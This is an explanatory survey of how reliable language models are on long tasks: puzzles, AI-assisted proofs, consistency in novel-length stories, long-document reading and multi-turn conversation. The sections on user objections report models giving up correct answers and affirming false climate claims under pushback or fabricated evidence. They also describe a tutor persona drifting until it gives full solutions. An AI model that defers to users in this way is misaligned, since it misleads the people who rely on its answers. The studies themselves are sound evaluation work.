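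Voting lowers accuracy at such steps. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes selects it only 23% of the time. The models mostly chose the right move and then miscopied the board, leaving out or adding a checker in a long row of identical letters. Tower of Hanoi has no such row because each disc has its own number. Different models also made mistakes at different steps, which suggests that nothing in the puzzle itself makes those steps hard.

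Pushkin and Abbé reduced the problem by having the model predict eight moves at once from both the current position and the previous one, then combining the predictions. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only about half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two or three moves earlier. With this method, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved the 323-move puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour in 80% of runs. Each solution took about 43.5 million tokens, which makes the method far too expensive for ordinary use.

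### Longer tasks for newer models

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these studies of Apple's puzzles. Tests on other puzzles suggest that some of the pattern persisted in models newer than those of early 2025. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved four of five normal examples of a logic puzzle called Mosaic, using about 21,900 tokens on each. It solved none of the five hard examples and used about 8,900 tokens on each. It also failed all five hard examples of another puzzle, Keen, but its token use nearly tripled. So models sometimes, but not always, use fewer tokens on the harder puzzles they fail.

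By late 2026, researchers were testing models on much less mechanical tasks. *Openhagen Worlds*, published in November, simulates scientific investigations in which each stage depends on earlier results. GPT-6.1 Sol solved most of the short investigations and 8 of 14 with eight stages, while a program written for the purpose solved 13 of 14. The researchers then examined 32 failures on investigations of 12 to 20 stages and found that the model had used up its budget every time. In 29 cases, it still had space in the notebook it could use to record results. In the other three, it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had dropped out of its context window.

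These are failures to keep track of a long project, a different weakness from miscopying a row of checkers. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports similar failures among 15 leading models on 77 long tasks done through a computer's command line. The models had trouble preserving their progress and turning partial solutions into finished ones, as well as with the reasoning at each point.

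### Proofs of open problems

While models were still making such mistakes, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

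A result from July shows that an answer can be trusted even if the model that produced it cannot, provided the answer is easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It states that if such a rule stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo it. With the help of Anthropic's Fable model, someone found a rule in three dimensions that meets this condition but cannot be undone in this way. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. Ten choices for each of just 30 coefficients already give $10^{30}$ candidates, so something had to guide the search.

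The Riemann hypothesis is harder to check, because no single example can prove it. It concerns prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as one counts higher. There are 25 up to 100 and 37,607,912,018 up to a trillion. A formula called the logarithmic integral, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, estimates how many primes there are up to *x*, and for a trillion it is off by only about 38,000. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about a related function, which implies that the estimate stays this good forever. If $\pi(x)$ is the true count, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards

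$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

A computer can test this for as many values of *x* as it likes and still leave infinitely many untested.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By his account, as summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a program can check whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. It runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams,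 2026). The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers.

### How checking makes a long proof possible

No process with an ordinary error rate could write 17 million correct lines without checks. Even if each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be about one in 24 million.

Checking each step greatly reduces the number of attempts a model needs to complete a long proof. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. If the model has to write the whole proof before it is checked, it needs about $10^{30}$ attempts on average. If Lean checks every step and the model repeats only the ones that fail, it needs about 200 attempts at single steps. Lean also avoids the weakness of voting, which selects the most common answer even if it is wrong. With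 a proof-checker, one correct attempt is enough, however many wrong ones come before it.

But Lean can't supply ideas. It accepts any valid step, including millions that lead nowhere, so the person or the model still has to choose a promising direction and break the problem into parts small enough to prove. Lean also can't check whether the statement it has verified is the one people care about. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explained on the day of the announcement that experts had to confirm that the theorem in the code really was the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the following day.

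People may take much longer to understand the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

These results show that language models can do more than repeat reasoning from their training data, since nobody had written these proofs before. They also make it hard to argue that models can only help build correct arguments up to a fixed length. It is less clear how much the model contributed on its own, at least for the Riemann hypothesis, where an expert directed the search.

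The proofs don't show how often a model's unchecked answer is right, because the checker removes failed attempts before anyone sees them. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test aimed at that question. Levytam (2026) reports in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* that the test repeats simple questions with slight variations and measures whether a model keeps giving the right answer.

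## Can models write a long story without contradicting themselves?

By 2026, the best models could write stories of several thousand words in which a model judge found almost no contradictions. But in novel-length stories, judges report several contradictions per 10,000 words, even from systems built to prevent them, and judges miss many. No program can check a story the way the proof checker Lean checks that each line of a proof follows from the earlier ones, so it is up to the model to avoid contradictions or a reader to notice them.

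### Why contradictions creep in

A model chooses most of a story's details as it writes. If it gives a character green eyes in the first scene, the only record of that choice is usually the text. Six thousand words later, the model has to retrieve "green" from about 8,000 tokens back, and "brown" would fit the new sentence just as well. It can often reproduce a conventional detail, such as a king's crown, without retrieving it, but it has to retrieve an unusual one. OpenAI reported that GPT-3's longer texts sometimes contradicted themselves.

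The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the story. Any two facts could conflict, and $n$ facts form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 facts and 499,500 for 1,000. A novelist can keep notes and revise earlier chapters, but a model writing straight through can't change what it has already written. A plan made beforehand seldom covers every detail, such as eye colours and street names.

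Consistency is only one part of good writing. A story in which nothing happens is easy to keep consistent, and a good novel may contain a wrong date. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes experiments that scored stories for coherence, a broader measure than freedom from contradiction. Human-written stories got the highest combined score, although models came close on some aspects. They were also harder for language models to predict, which may reflect greater originality.

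### ConStory-Bench

The most detailed test of consistency is ConStory-Bench, which Li and colleagues presented in *Lost in Stories* in March 2026. They took stories from seven public collections and had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, turn them into 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of these, 751 give only a situation, such as a dog that has lived on table scraps and must start a strict diet. In the others, the model must continue an opening (432), expand an outline (422) or connect a given beginning and ending (395).

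The benchmark divides its five categories of contradiction into 19 kinds:

| Category | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates; conflicting durations; someone in two places at once; effects without causes; causes that break the story's logic; abandoned plot threads |
| Characterisation | Faulty memories; knowledge a character couldn't have; skills that come and go; forgotten abilities |
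| World and setting | Broken laws of the story's world; broken social rules without consequences; shifting geography |
| Factual detail | Changed appearances; changed names; numbers that don't agree |
| Narrative style | Unexplained shifts in point of view, tone or style |

A checking system built on o4-mini then works in four stages:

1. It searches the story for suspicious passages, with a separate prompt for each category.
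2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, the kind of error and the reason they conflict.
4. It puts the results, with the position of each quotation, into a standard report.

If a story has *e* errors in *w* words, its error density is

$$\frac{e}{w/10{,}000}$$

A model's score is the average error density of its stories, measured in errors per 10,000 words. Each story counts equally whatever its length, so an error in a short story raises the score more. One error adds 5 to the density of a 2,000-word story but only 1 to that of a 10,000-word story. This is why Claude Sonnet 4.5's published score is 0.520, even though it averaged 0.37 errors and 8,929 words per story, or 0.41 errors per 10,000 words.

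These are some of the results. DOME and SuperWriter are systems that write in several stages, described below.

| Model or system | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Average errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| SuperWriter | 0.674 | 6,036 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
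| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

Many models wrote far less than the prompt asked for. GPT-4o never reached 3,000 words, so it made as few errors per story as GPT-5 while writing about a seventh as much. To account for this, Li and colleagues also gave each story a quality score of $w/(1+e)$, ranked the models on each prompt and averaged the ranks. This measure strongly rewards length, so DOME ranks ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro despite having more than three times the error density.

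The text and the main results table give different average ranks. GPT-5's is 2.80 in the text and 3.05 in the table, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is 4.54 in the text and 4.9 in the table. GPT-5 ranks first in both. A larger problem, reported in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* by Zhennan Wan and Jianfei Chen, is that the benchmark's released code counts the kinds of error in a story rather than the number of contradictions. A story that changes three characters' eye colours would be counted as having one error, not three.

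### When and where the errors appear

Errors grew roughly in proportion to story length. If every pair of facts were equally likely to clash, doubling the length would quadruple the errors. The slower growth may mean that most early details never come up again, or that the checker misses a larger share of errors in longer stories.

The averages Li and colleagues give don't show the clustering of contradictions they report between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. For six of the seven kinds of error they list, the contradiction comes on average 34% to 49% of the way through, and shifts in point of view come at 12%. If the two conflicting passages fell at random places, the later one would come 67% of the way through on average. The reported contradictions therefore come earlier than they would by chance, perhaps because the checker finds more of them near the beginning. The two passages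 are on average 31% of the story apart for geography and 30% for dates, but only 5% for shifts in point of view, so keeping the narrator's viewpoint steady depends much less on distant text.

Contradictions also tend to appear where the model is less certain of the next token. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

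$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In two Qwen3 models, average entropy was 12% and 19% higher in the contradictory passages than in the whole text. This fits the idea that a model picks among several plausible details when it can't recover the original one. But contradictions usually involve names, numbers or descriptions, which are hard to predict even when they are right. A fairer test would compare contradictory details with correct ones of the same kind.

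### How many contradictions does the judge miss or invent?

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another Qwen3 model write 200 stories with five deliberate contradictions in each. The checker found 550 of the 1,000 contradictions, and 88% of its 622 reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found 14% on average according to the results table, or 17% according to the text. They are a weak baseline, because they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, which is less than five minutes per story if they worked eight hours a day.

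The 88% doesn't carry over to the best models. The checker made 72 wrong reports on the 200 stories, or 0.36 per story, which is four times the total number of errors per story that it reported for GPT-5. False alarms must have been rarer in GPT-5's stories, but even a few would make up much of its score. (Some of the 72 may also have been real contradictions that nobody planted.)

Some published examples of detected contradictions are doubtful. In one, the narrator lives beneath the ruins of an opera house and later describes a night when it "was alive with anticipation". That could easily be a memory from before the building fell into ruin. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) uses a stricter definition of contradiction. The earlier text must state or unavoidably imply a fact, the later text must conflict with that fact about the same thing at the same time, and nothing in the later passage may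 reconcile the two. The opera house example would probably not count, because the passages can refer to different times.

The wording of the judge's instructions can greatly affect how many contradictions it reports. Wan and Chen's prompt told the judge to report only contradictions that appeared after a marker in the story. On 20 stories, the judge reported nearly three times as many contradictions when the marker was placed before the first chapter as when it was left out. The researchers checked the reports by hand and found that about the same share were correct in both cases. The judge found 38% of the confirmed contradictions without the marker and 91% with it. A prompt that refers to a missing marker is unusually confusing, but the result shows that a low count may reflect the instructions as much as the story.

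Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable. In *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 writing alone scores 0.067 on 38 of the ConStory-Bench prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. GPT-5.4 scores 0.193 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.199. With Wan and Chen's judge and instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna scores 5.4, about 80 times GPT-5.5's score. The models differ, but most of that gap probably comes from the judging. If GPT-5.5's stories were about 9,000 words long, its score is also based on only two or three reported errors across all 38 stories.

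### Outlines, records and teams of models

One remedy is to plan the story first. Re3, a 2022 system, has a model plan, draft and revise a story in repeated rounds, and DOC, from 2023, adds a more detailed outline. An outline keeps the main events in order, but these systems finish it before they write the chapters. If the model gives a character a scar in chapter three, the outline won't include it when the model writes chapter nine.

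DOME therefore lets the outline change during the writing and keeps a database of facts. It extracts the people, things and relations in each new part, then looks up the relevant ones before writing the next. SuperWriter has the model plan and write, then review and revise its own work. Neither system matched GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ConStory-Bench. That comparison doesn't show whether the extra stages helped, because each system's results also depend on its underlying model.

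Ma and colleagues ran five multi-stage systems, including their own, MUSE, on four models and compared each combination with the same model writing alone. Error density was higher in all 20 combinations. With GPT-5.5, MUSE raised the density from 0.067 to 2.117, while the score for writing quality rose from 83 to 89 out of 100. In MUSE, different roles design the plot, act out the characters, write the scenes and review them. Each scene is written in a new session that receives only selected information about the rest of the story. The missing information may explain the extra contradictions, since a 10,000-word story fits easily in a modern context window and a model writing alone can refer to all of it.

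More systematic checking may avoid this problem. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, describe a system that writes one scene at a time:

1. It stores the facts that must not change, such as the characters' traits and the rules of the world.
2. It keeps a second record of events, relationships, times and unresolved matters, and updates it as the story develops.
3. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what must not happen.
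4. The model writes the scene, and the system checks it against the list and the records. It looks harder at sentences where the model seemed uncertain.
5. If it finds a conflict, the model rewrites the sentences responsible. Only an accepted scene enters the record.

In the story about Ana and her pencils, the first record would be that she is an only child, and the check should stop the scene where she calls her brother.

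The researchers tried this with three models on 20 prompts at each length. The table gives the average number of errors per 10,000 words.

| Minimum length | Model alone | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.411 | 0.560 | 0.056 |
| 6,000 words | 0.435 | 0.327 | 0.141 |
| 12,000 words | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.174 |

DOME helped at one length and not at the others, while ConWriter did better at all three. But some of ConWriter's gains are based on very few errors. For Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, Li, Yang and colleagues report a 79% reduction in error density. The scores and lengths imply that the checker found exactly one error in the 20 stories with ConWriter and one in the 20 without it. The density fell only because ConWriter's error was in a story of about 14,000 words. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more convincing. At the same length, its density fell from 1.07 to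 0.13, with only one error left in 20 stories.

On a sample of the prompts, ConWriter used three to thirteen times as many tokens as the model alone. It was also unreliable with GPT-5 on stories of 6,000 words or more. After repeated requests for corrections, GPT-5 sometimes left the errors in place, or fixed them but missed the required length.

A record can also cause contradictions if it doesn't distinguish what is true from what a character believes. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it to a hollow book while he is away. A model that receives only the key's current location may send Leo to the book. The study's system records each character's beliefs separately, so Leo looks in the drawer first. On 200 stories written with GPT-5, this system scored 0.185, where lower is better, and the next-best memory system scored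 0.385.

### Stories as long as novels

Records become more useful when a story is too long to write in one go. Wan and Chen tested this with stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. A judge reading a whole book misses too many contradictions, so they had it check only roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them. When they planted explicit contradictions, the judge found them just as well after a very long text as after a shorter one.

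They compared two ways of remembering the story, both with the same fixed outline. In the first, the model rewrites a summary of the story so far after every chapter. Each rewrite can drop or change a detail that a later chapter needs. In the second, the model updates separate entries for the characters, past events and unresolved plot points, such as an unexplained clue. It can also search or reread earlier chapters. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words, counting each one separately.

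| Model and method | 10,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, separate entries | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, separate entries | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The density rose by 29% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna with the summary, compared with 13% and 6% with separate entries. The entries made no clear difference for GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words but a substantial one at 100,000. The entries for a whole novel covered only about a dozen characters and 120 to 160 events. A 100,000-word story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $1.32 to write.

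They tested each part's effect by having DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 20,000-word stories without it. Stories written with the full system had 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. That rose to 9.4 without the entries and to 9.8 without the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters. The model rarely used the correction tool, so the gain came mostly from looking things up before writing.

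Even the better method left about seven reported contradictions in the last 10,000 words of a novel, and there is little evidence from human readers to check that figure against. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) had people rate model-written books averaging 49,000 words, but they read only five passages from each, too little to catch most contradictions between distant chapters. They also agreed poorly in their ratings of coherence and other qualities, with an agreement score of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement.

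## Can models follow a long text and keep to their own position in conversation?

A model that writes a story has to stay consistent with details it chose itself, while one that reads a novel or talks with a user also has to keep track of what someone else wrote. By late 2026, the best models could answer almost nine in ten questions that combine facts from long documents, but they failed more than half the time on a stricter test with long medical records. In conversation, models often commit to an answer too early when the user reveals facts gradually, and many give up correct answers when the user objects.

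### Why a text can fit in the window and still go unused

A large context window lets a model take in a whole novel, but doesn't ensure that it will find and combine the right parts. Each attention operation divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens read so far. Suppose only one of *n* tokens matters, and its score is higher than all the others' by *g*. If the other scores are equal, its share of the weight is

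$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}$$

With *g* = 7, the right token gets 52% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only 1% among 100,000. This makes long texts harder but sets no fixed limit, because a network can learn to give the right token a larger lead and runs many attention operations at once.

Models do well when the answer is in one conspicuous sentence. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. GPT-4 Turbo found the sentence every time in texts of about 128,000 tokens. But to decide whether a character in a novel has been lying, a reader may have to combine hints that look unimportant on their own and are spread over a dozen chapters. A transformer also processes text from left to right, so a question that comes after the book can't affect how the network processes the book.

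### True and false claims about new novels

To test this harder kind of reading, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, asked 23 people to write pairs of claims about novels they had read. Each pair has one true and one false claim about the same event or character. The test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books averaging 98,500 words. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to know the plots from training.

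The model received a whole book and one claim, which it had to label true or false. The claims came in pairs, one true and one false, and the model scored a point only if it labeled both correctly. A model that always answers "true" gets half the claims right but no pairs, and one that guesses at random gets 25% of the pairs. Pairing also catches a model that accepts a true claim only because it sounds plausible, since the false claim usually sounds plausible too.

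GPT-4o did best, labeling both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4%. No open-weight model reached 25%, the score expected from random guessing. A model can score below chance if it tends to give both claims in a pair the same label, because one is true and the other is false.

People did much better on the task. New readers of six of the books checked 152 claims and agreed with the original label on 148, or 97.4%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, which count pairs of claims rather than single claims. But even if GPT-4o got one claim right in every pair it failed, it labelled at most 78% of claims correctly.

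On average, the commercial models got 59.8% of pairs right when one or two sentences were enough to judge them, and 41.6% when a reader had to reason over the whole book. This fits the idea that combining facts is harder than finding one, but the sample is small. Karpinska and colleagues had readers classify only 121 pairs this way, and about 15 of those needed just one or two sentences.

GPT-4o made some use of the full text. It got 58% of pairs right with the whole book, compared with 51% on almost the same pairs when it received only the 50 excerpts that a keyword search ranked highest.

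### Finding plot holes

Detecting a plot hole is harder in one respect, because the reader doesn't know in advance which facts to check. Ahuja and colleagues tested this in 2025 with their altered stories, in which a model had rewritten the later acts to contradict the first. People checked about 300 of them and confirmed a contradiction in 207. The researchers mixed these with 207 unaltered stories and asked models whether each story contained a contradiction. They also made a set of 200 longer stories. Guessing would get about half the answers right in both sets.

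| Reader | Stories averaging 731 words | Stories averaging 2,703 words |
|---|---|---|
| Nine English students (50 stories) | 76% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, writing out steps | 64% | 56% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 63% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 53% |

In the last column, only o1's score is clearly above chance. Longer reasoning gave little or no help. From low to high effort, o1's score went from 71% to 69% on the short stories, and o3-mini's fell from 53% to 45% on the longer ones.

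The models often found two relevant passages but wrongly marked them as contradictory. They flagged a character's bluff as a contradiction, or magic in a fairy tale as an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported an error in a story where a character vows not to try on any suit more than once and then tries on several different suits. The students rarely made such mistakes, and most of their errors came from overlooking details.

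Length seems to hinder newer models less when the contradiction is explicit, as in the 2026 tests with contradictions planted in novel-length stories.

### Long documents in late 2026

Newer tests use working documents instead of fiction. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks models, designed its long-context test so that answers require information from several places in the documents. Kimi K3 led the current version, *AA-LCR v1.1*, in November 2026 with 88.7%, and the next two models were within 2.4 points. The documents run from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, so even the longest are shorter than an average NoCha novel. The scores show that models can combine facts from long documents, but not that they can follow the plot of any book.

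Models do much worse when they must leave nothing out. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a model reads long, fragmented medical records and gathers the information an insurance claim reviewer would need. An answer passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the record. On the two hardest sets of questions, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 43.9% of the time.

Models fail this test in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a complete answer 64.8% of the time but passed only 41.7% of the time, so about 23% of its answers were complete but contradicted the record. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 98.9%, but its pass rate was no higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5's, so it must have failed mostly by leaving things out. Someone using such a summary would need to check for both contradictions and omissions.

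### The same task, whole or in pieces

In a conversation, a model often has to act before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts performance by giving models the same task either all at once or in pieces. In one task, a school math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours.

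When the problem is split across messages, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60, and the last one mentions the melting. A model that calculates three hours before it learns about the melting has to abandon that answer.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing programs and database queries. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Average performance was 90% with the whole task at once and 65% with the pieces. (The researchers also give the average fall as 35% and as 39%, probably because they averaged over models and tasks in different ways.)

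Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. Aptitude is how well a model does in its best runs of a task, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Suppose a model scores 90 in its best runs and 80 in its worst when it gets the whole task at once, but 80 and 30 when it gets the task in pieces. Its aptitude has fallen by 10 points, and its unreliability has risen from 10 to 50. In the actual results, aptitude also fell slightly and unreliability rose a lot. More capable models tended to be more reliable when given the whole task, but all the models were very unreliable when given the pieces.

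Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations, which are too short for forgetting to be a likely cause. The models tended to write long replies, offer a full solution too soon and fill in missing details with wrong assumptions. They then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts, much as earlier mistakes led to new ones in the running-total task.

The researchers think that real conversations would go worse than their simulations, which always ended with enough information to solve the task. But a real user may notice and correct the model's wrong assumptions, which the simulated user had no instructions to do. The newest models in the study date from early 2025. The results suggest that when a conversation with such a model goes wrong, users can remedy it by starting again with all the requirements in one message.

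### When the user objects

A model may also answer correctly and then abandon its answer when challenged. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models about 700 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and general knowledge. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight challenges in random order, none of which gave a reason to think the answer was wrong. Some challenges only questioned the answer or disagreed with it. Others were rude or reproachful, claimed expertise, appealed to what most people think or suggested a particular wrong answer.

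The table gives results for six of the models. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of correct answers that a model abandoned at least once during the eight challenges.

| Model | Correct at first | Abandoned at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 40% |
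| Claude 4.5 | 95% | 52% |

Claude 4.5 initially answered the most questions correctly but abandoned the largest share of those answers, so answering correctly and keeping to the answer are separate abilities. Newer models were not always steadier, since GPT-5.2 abandoned more answers than GPT-5.1. The lowest rates may reflect random errors rather than pressure. If a model made a random error in 0.6% of its replies, about 5% of its answers would change at least once in eight turns.

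Most of the changes were temporary. In every model, the most common pattern was to give wrong answers for two or more turns and then return to the right one. All nine models except Claude 4.5 were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model, while claiming expertise was generally the least effective.

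Li and colleagues attribute half of the failures to self-doubt and social conformity, but they sorted most failures by the kind of challenge that came before them. These two labels cover five of the eight challenges, so they would account for about half of the failures even if every challenge worked equally well. The labels are therefore weak evidence of why the models changed their answers.

Models abandoned correct answers more widely in a study of climate questions that UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a reprinted UN News report, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its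 correct answers. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. That is a share of the changed answers, not of all correct answers. If few models later returned to the right answer, the first objection alone lowered accuracy by roughly 25 to 28 points. The disagreement always came before the fabricated evidence, so the answers most likely to change had already changed by the time the evidence appeared. The figure therefore doesn't show that disagreement is more persuasive than fabricated evidence.

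Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model eventually confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, but Global Issues says this of only some models. The fabricated evidence may have worked partly because models judge evidence poorly. When the researchers asked them whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time.

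### Forgetting, assuming and giving way

These failures can look the same to a user, who sees only that the model has contradicted something said earlier. The causes differ, and so do the ways to test for them:

- If the model has lost track of an earlier fact, errors should increase with the length of the text, and repeating the fact should help.
- If it made a wrong assumption, the error can appear within two turns. Repeating the facts may not be enough while the wrong attempt is still in the conversation, so a fresh start is a better test.
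- If it is deferring to the user, it changes a correct answer after an objection that adds no information. A neutral message of the same length should have much less effect.

Persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from a role it has been given, could have several causes. Suppose a developer tells a model to act as a tutor who gives hints but never the solution. After an hour of conversation, the model writes out a full solution. The instruction may have had too little influence after so much text, the model may have wrongly treated the lesson as over, or the pupil's repeated requests may have led it to comply. Repeating the instruction would probably help in the first case but might do little in the third.

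Training probably contributes to deference. Li and colleagues cite research showing that people who judge answers tend to prefer ones that match their own beliefs, so training on human preferences can reward agreement. An experiment at the Oxford Internet Institute gives more direct evidence about a related trait, warmth. Models became less accurate when researchers trained them to be warmer, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (2026). Models trained the same way to give colder, more direct replies stayed as accurate or improved slightly, so the warmth rather than the extra training seems to have caused the drop.

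### When a model should change its answer

Changing an answer is right when the user supplies a relevant fact, points out a real mistake or explains that the model misunderstood the question. Even a bare objection can be informative, because people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *a* the share of right answers that users dispute and *b* the share of wrong answers that they dispute. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right is

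$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Suppose users dispute 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If an answer was 90% likely to be right, an objection lowers this to 60%. The model should check its work, but the answer is still probably right. For a well-established fact that is 99.9% likely to be right, the probability falls only to 99.4%. A model therefore shouldn't abandon the finding that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change just because a user objects.

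Both studies of pressure challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score. That model would fail the snowball problem, which requires changing the answer from three hours to five given new information about the melting. A fair test would also challenge wrong answers and include good objections.

Li and colleagues found that a model's confidence was not a good guide to whether its answer was correct, so a model could not rely on it to decide when to hold firm and when to reconsider. When they compared a correct answer with an incorrect one, the correct answer had the higher confidence only about 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They also tried to steady the model's answers by including its confidence in the conversation, but random values worked better than the real ones.

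## Why do models state things that are false?

Models also make false statements when nobody has objected to their answers. Some repeat common human mistakes. Others are guesses about facts that the training data barely cover, and the usual way of grading models rewards such guesses. A model may also give a wrong answer even though it can state the relevant facts when asked for them separately. Each explanation has good evidence behind it, but none accounts for every error.

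### Copying human mistakes

A language model may give a false answer because its training data make that answer likely. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods and includes 817 questions meant to provoke them, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. A model that predicts its training text better should produce more imitative falsehoods, but fewer errors such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1,241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643).

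Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as true. They therefore also judged whether each answer was informative.

| Who answered | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million weights | 37% | 14% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, told to be truthful | 58% | 21% |
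| One person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The share of true answers nearly halved from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest. But the smallest model often avoided falsehood by giving irrelevant answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size. Similarly, telling the largest model to be truthful mostly made it less informative. Evasion doesn't fully explain the drop in true answers, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test.

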